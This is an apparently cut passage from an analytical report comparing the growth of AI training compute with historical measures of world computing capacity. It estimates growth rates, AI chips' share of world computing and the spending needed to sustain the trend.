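Better methods loosen the limit in one sense, because they let a training run achieve more with the same compute. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on slightly better chips. If methods improve 3-fold a year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, effective compute, which is the product of the two, grows 13.5-fold and doubles every 3.2 months. If growth in training compute slows to 2.5-fold a year, matching the stock, effective compute still grows 7.5-fold and doubles every 4.1 months.

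That calculation assumes that methods keep improving at the same pace with less compute, which is doubtful. Researchers find better methods by running experiments on the same chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* also points out that DeepSeek's most valuable innovations work best at large scale. A slowdown in compute would therefore probably also slow the improvement of methods, though nobody has measured well by how much. Epoch expects no "wall" when the headroom runs out, because chips will keep improving and the stock can grow for years on flat spending.

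### Signs that the limit has begun to bind

Slower growth in the largest training runs does not by itself show that a shortage of chips is limiting them. OpenAI's training run for Astra was only twice the size of Grok 4's, but the company had enough chips for a much larger one. Either it was unwilling to take chips away from experiments and customers, or it saw too little benefit in a larger run.

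Clearer evidence would be a developer that uses most of its research chips for one run, trains for six months or more, and still can't increase its training compute faster than its fleet grows. Slower fleet growth could also be evidence. OpenAI's capacity grew about one and a half times as fast as the world's in 2025. If that ratio fell to 1 while OpenAI was still trying to buy more, its share of the world's capacity would have reached its limit.

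Prices are harder to interpret. The rise in chip rents in 2026 shows that compute was scarce, but a surge in users would cause scarcity even if training runs had not grown. If a developer cut back its paid services to free chips for training, that would be stronger evidence that training was straining the supply, because the developer would be giving up revenue.

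## Comparison with the earlier growth of world computing

The stock of AI compute has grown faster than any earlier broad measure of the world's computing capacity. From 1986 to 2007, the capacity of computers that people operate directly grew about 1.6-fold a year, and the capacity of chips built into other devices grew about 1.9-fold a year. The stock of Nvidia AI compute grew 2.3-fold a year from 2019 to 2024, and sales of all major AI chips have grown about 2.5-fold a year since then.

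### The world's computers from 1986 to 2007

The fullest inventory is Hilbert and López's *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011). For each kind of device, they multiplied the number installed by its typical performance, then added up the results.

The inventory divides computers into two groups. General-purpose computers run whatever tasks their users choose, and include pocket calculators, personal computers, servers and mainframes, supercomputers, game consoles and mobile phones. Application-specific computers do a fixed job inside another device. This group is too large to count in full, so the inventory covers only microcontrollers (which run appliances), signal processors (which convert sound and other signals to and from digital form) and GPUs.

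Hilbert and López used millions of instructions per second (MIPS) as their common unit. An instruction is one basic order to a processor, such as to add or compare two numbers. They chose MIPS because statistics in that unit were widely available, not because it was better in theory. They converted the speeds of GPUs and supercomputers from FLOP/s to MIPS.

| Year | General-purpose capacity (MIPS) | Growth factor per year since the previous row | Leading devices |
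|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 3.0 × 10<sup>8</sup> | – | Pocket calculators (41%) |
| 1993 | 4.4 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 1.47 | Personal computers, servers and mainframes |
| 2000 | 2.9 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 1.82 | Personal computers (86%) |
| 2007 | 6.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 1.56 | Personal computers (66%), game consoles (25%), phones (6%) |

The paper's summary gives 58% a year as the growth of general-purpose capacity, but the text shows that this is growth per head of world population. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) later gave the growth of total capacity as 61% a year. The capacity of application-specific computers grew 83% a year per head and 86% a year in total.

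In 1986, microcontrollers supplied 90% of the application-specific capacity in the sample. By 2007, GPUs supplied 97% of it and about 94% of all the computing capacity in the inventory. If these figures are right, GPUs, from which Nvidia's AI chips descend, already supplied most of the world's computing capacity five years before researchers began using them widely for neural networks.

The GPU figure of about 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> instructions a second looks too high, though. Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX, the fastest gaming card at the start of 2007, did about 3.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, reaching that figure would have taken over 500 million of those cards, but the world had roughly a billion PCs, and most had weak built-in graphics. If the average PC's graphics chip did 18 billion operations a second, the true total was a tenth of the estimate, and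 application-specific capacity grew about 1.7-fold a year instead of 1.86-fold.

### The cost of computing since the nineteenth century

A much longer series measures the cost of computing rather than how much of it existed. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) collected data on 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to PCs, and rated their speed relative to a person calculating by hand. Nordhaus had to link several tests because early machines could only add, while later ones ran scientific programs. As a check, a colleague timed a modern PC on simple additions and multiplications. It was 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the 410 billion in the linked index.

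Progress was slow until about 1945, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. The best machines before the Second World War were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person with a pencil, and productivity in computing rose about 3% a year. Nordhaus puts the growth rate at 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64% a year after that. He states these rates as logarithms, so a dollar bought 1.45 times as much computing as the year before in the first period (*e*<sup>0.37</sup>) and 1.9 times as much in the second.

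The later rate, a 1.9-fold yearly increase in computing per dollar, is probably somewhat too high. Official US price indexes for computers imply a factor of about 1.26 a year from 1969 to 2004, and academic studies imply 1.4 to 1.5. Nordhaus argues that the official indexes track the prices of components instead of performance. But general-purpose capacity grew only 1.6-fold a year, so at the 1.9-fold rate, spending on those computers would have had to shrink by about 15% a year, which plainly didn't happen. At a 1.45-fold rate, spending would have grown 11% a year, which is more plausible.

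Nordhaus also made an order-of-magnitude estimate of US computing power per hour of work. It was about a thousandth of one person's calculating speed in 1900, about equal to one person's in the middle of the century and 10<sup>12</sup> times one person's in 2005. If the middle of the century is taken as 1950, it grew 1.15-fold a year from 1900 to 1950 and 1.65-fold a year from 1950 to 2005. The second rate is close to Hilbert and López's 1.58-fold a year per head, although the two estimates cover different places and years.

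### Supercomputers since 1993

Since June 1993, the TOP500 list has ranked the world's 500 fastest known supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Their combined speed on this test was 1.17 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s on the first list, according to TOP500 (2018). It had reached 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s by late 2013, according to a report in Vice, and TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) put it at 1.87 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s in June 2026. The combined speed therefore grew by a factor of 1.82 a year up to late 2013 and 1.41 a year after that.

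The list's editors found that the slowdown came mainly from the size of the machines. In Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, the number of processors in a new system grew 1.29-fold a year until 2008 and only 1.07-fold afterwards, while the performance of each processor kept growing 1.45-fold. (The smallest machines on the list slowed down in 2008, five years before the total did.)

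Limits on power probably explain much of the slowdown. For decades, smaller transistors had also used proportionally less power, a pattern known as Dennard scaling. Strohmaier later blamed the end of Dennard scaling for the slowdown, according to The Next Platform. A laboratory that already uses all the power its building can supply has to build a bigger facility or wait for more efficient chips. TOP500 reported that the average system's time on the list had tripled since 2008.

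Growth has picked up recently. The combined score was 8.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> in June 2024, according to *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026), so it grew about 1.5-fold a year over the next two years. However, one new Chinese machine, LineShine, accounted for 59% of the increase in the first half of 2026. The November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever by a wide margin, according to TOP500 (2026).

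The list also omits many large computers because owners submit their own results. Most AI companies don't take part, and The Next Platform notes that China's national laboratories no longer do. Microsoft's Eagle, which uses H100s, is seventh on the list and reaches 66% of its peak speed on the test. An H100 has a peak of 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so at the same efficiency the 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus would have scored about 8.9 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s in March 2025. That is more than the combined score of all 500 listed machines nine months earlier. The slowdown since 2013 is real for government and university machines, but the list no longer shows how fast the world's large computers are growing.

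### World capacity after 2007

Nobody has repeated the full inventory. Hilbert's later updates cover storage and telecommunications but not computing, so only rough estimates of computing exist for the years since.

Vipul Naik extrapolated the old growth rates and put world capacity in early 2014 at 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> instructions a second. Grace (2016) of AI Impacts showed that this could not be right: she updated his figure, multiplied it by the price of computing, and got a hardware stock worth between 40% and 4,000% of the world's total wealth.

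She instead started from spending on computing hardware, which was $300 billion to $1,500 billion a year worldwide around 2015. At current prices, that would support a stock of 7.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> to 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. The lower end was below Hilbert and López's total for 2007, and the stock had surely not shrunk since then, so she raised the lower end to 2 × 10<sup>20</sup>. Even the upper end implied that world capacity had grown no more than about 25% a year since 2007, far below the earlier rate. She had no explanation for such a sharp slowdown.

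An overestimate of GPU capacity in 2007 would explain most of the apparent slowdown. If GPUs had a tenth of the capacity the inventory lists, the world total for 2007 would fall to about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup>, and there would be no reason to raise the lower end of the 2015 range. Growth from 2007 to 2015 would then be 1.1- to 1.6-fold a year, a range too wide to show whether growth slowed at all.

### Growth rates compared

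| What grew | Period | Growth factor per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US computing power per hour worked | 1900 to 1950 | 1.15 | 60 |
| US computing power per hour worked | 1950 to 2005 | 1.65 | 17 |
| Computing per dollar | 1945 to 1980 | 1.45 | 22 |
| Computing per dollar | 1980 to 2006 | 1.90 | 13 |
| General-purpose capacity, world | 1986 to 2007 | 1.61 | 17 |
| Application-specific capacity, world | 1986 to 2007 | 1.86 | 13 |
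| TOP500 combined score | 1993 to 2013 | 1.82 | 14 |
| World capacity (Grace) | 2007 to 2015 | 1.25 or less | 37 or more |
| TOP500 combined score | 2013 to 2026 | 1.41 | 24 |
| Installed Nvidia AI chips | 2019 to 2024 | 2.3 | 10 |
| Sales of all major AI chips | 2024 to mid-2026 | 2.5 | 9 |

Over ten years, capacity increases about 120-fold if it grows 1.61 times a year, and about 4,100-fold if it grows 2.3 times a year. However, the AI figures cover a much shorter period than most of the others. General-purpose capacity also grew unusually fast for a time, with annual growth peaking at 88% in 1998 before slowing.

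### Why AI compute grows faster

AI compute started from almost nothing. When a stock is tiny, a modest sum of money can double it without requiring large cuts elsewhere. A small base makes fast growth possible but does not guarantee it. According to Naik (2014), supercomputers made up 0.03% of general-purpose capacity in 2007, and their growth slowed soon afterwards.

The larger cause is faster growth in spending. Performance per dollar has improved by 30% to 50% a year for AI chips, no faster than the academic studies found for ordinary computers and more slowly than Nordhaus found for the years after 1980. Spending on AI chips has to grow by 70% to 90% a year to sustain the trend, while spending on ordinary computers probably grew by about 10% a year.

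Supercomputers show the same difference. In the leading AI machines, the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew about 1.6-fold a year. In ordinary supercomputers after 2008, the number of processors grew 1.07-fold a year and the performance of each grew 1.45-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the faster growth in the number of chips accounts for about four fifths of the gap between the two overall growth rates.

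Some of that money may have come from other kinds of computing. A cloud company that buys AI servers can put off replacing its ordinary ones, and AI companies may buy the chips a laboratory wanted. The record low number of new TOP500 systems fits this explanation, but tight research budgets or a wait for new chips could also explain it.

Part of the improvement in AI chips comes from tensor cores, which multiply blocks of numbers, and from lower precision. A second TOP500 test lets a machine do most of the work at low precision and then correct the answer to 64-bit accuracy. This made LineShine, which has no GPUs, 3.6 times as fast, and a Japanese system built from Nvidia B200s 24.4 times as fast. Ordinary computing benefits little, because spreadsheets and web browsers spend little of their time multiplying blocks of numbers.

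### Instructions and 8-bit operations

Instructions per second and 8-bit operations per second measure different things. A single instruction on an H100 can multiply two blocks of 16-bit numbers, which takes about half a million additions and multiplications. An H100 running at its peak executes only about 2 billion such instructions a second, which is fewer than the number of ordinary instructions one core of a modern PC executes, but it does thousands of times as many arithmetic operations as that core. Arithmetic operations are a much better measure of performance for training a neural network, while instructions are a much better measure for running a database, which involves mostly comparisons and jumps around memory.

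Researchers convert floating-point operations to instructions at different rates. Grace treats one floating-point operation as roughly one instruction. Nordhaus's conversion factors imply about three instructions for each 64-bit operation on a supercomputer. An 8-bit operation handles an eighth as many bits, and there is no agreed way to adjust for the difference.

Converting between units of computing at a fixed rate doesn't affect growth rates, and neither does any constant percentage error. The growth factors in the table are therefore comparable as long as each series keeps to one unit, although the shift to lower-precision arithmetic adds some growth to the AI series that the older ones lack. Shares of a combined total, however, depend directly on the conversion rate.

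### AI chips' share of world computing

No published count gives the capacity of all the world's other computers today, so the estimate here assumes that people use 5 billion smartphones averaging 0.5 trillion 32-bit operations a second, 1.5 billion PCs averaging 2 trillion and 300 million game consoles averaging 5 trillion. Together these do 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, and ordinary servers would add a little. The total fits Grace's original range for 2015 if capacity has since grown 1.2- to 1.6-fold a year.

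The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 equal about 20 million H100s. The next table compares them with the other computers in four ways. The last column shows how the share changes if the other computers have three times the assumed capacity or a third of it.

| How operations are counted | AI chips (per second) | Other computers (per second) | AI share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 32 bits, without matrix circuits | 1.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 16% | 6% to 36% |
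| Both at 8 bits, including AI circuits in phones | 4.0 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 5.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 43% | 20% to 69% |
| Both at 16 bits | 2.0 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 59% | 32% to 81% |
| AI chips at 8 bits, others at 32 | 4.0 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 85% | 66% to 94% |

The 8-bit and 16-bit comparisons assume that other computers double their speed each time the number of bits halves. The 8-bit comparison also adds a guess of 5 trillion operations a second for the AI circuits in an average phone, which accounts for nearly half of the other computers' total.

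AI chips' share of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025 is reasonably put at around half, but anything from a tenth to nine tenths is defensible. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of unit, so a better census of phones and PCs would reduce it only a little. The 16% figure understates the share because it leaves out the circuits that perform nearly all of an AI chip's computation. Counting a less precise 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one makes the 85% figure too high.

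AI chips make up a much larger share of the computing in use than of installed capacity. Hilbert and López estimated that people used only 6% to 9% of the installed capacity of general-purpose computers, since most of them sat idle most of the day. If other computers are in use 8% of the time and AI chips 70%, AI chips account for 93% of the capacity in use under the 16-bit comparison.

### How long a part can outgrow the whole

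AI compute cannot keep growing faster than world computing as a whole once it makes up nearly all of it. If *s* is AI's share at the start of a year, then:

growth factor of world capacity = *s* × growth factor of AI compute + (1 − *s*) × growth factor of the rest

If AI compute grew 2.5-fold a year and all other computing grew 1.25-fold, the world's total capacity would grow 1.26-fold a year when AI's share was 1%, 1.88-fold when it was 50% and 2.38-fold when it was 90%. The ratio of AI compute to other computing would double every year, so AI's share would rise from 1% to 50% in under seven years and reach 90% about three years later.

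On the 16-bit count, the last few years roughly followed this path. If the capacity of other computers grew 1.25-fold a year, Nvidia's AI chips made up about 1% of world capacity at the end of 2018, and all AI chips made up 59% by the end of 2025. World computing would then have about doubled in 2026, faster than in any of the three periods in Hilbert and López's inventory. On the 32-bit count, it would have grown only about 1.5-fold.

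The growth rates of AI computing and world computing must therefore eventually converge, but the formula doesn't determine whether AI will slow down or the total will speed up. That depends on spending. At the required rate of growth, yearly spending on AI chips would rise from $196 billion in 2025 to between $1.0 trillion and $1.3 trillion in 2028. A broad forecast that Grace cites put the world's total spending on computing hardware at $1.1 trillion in 2015. By about 2028, then, buyers could no longer fund further growth mainly with money from other computing and would have to draw on the rest of the economy.
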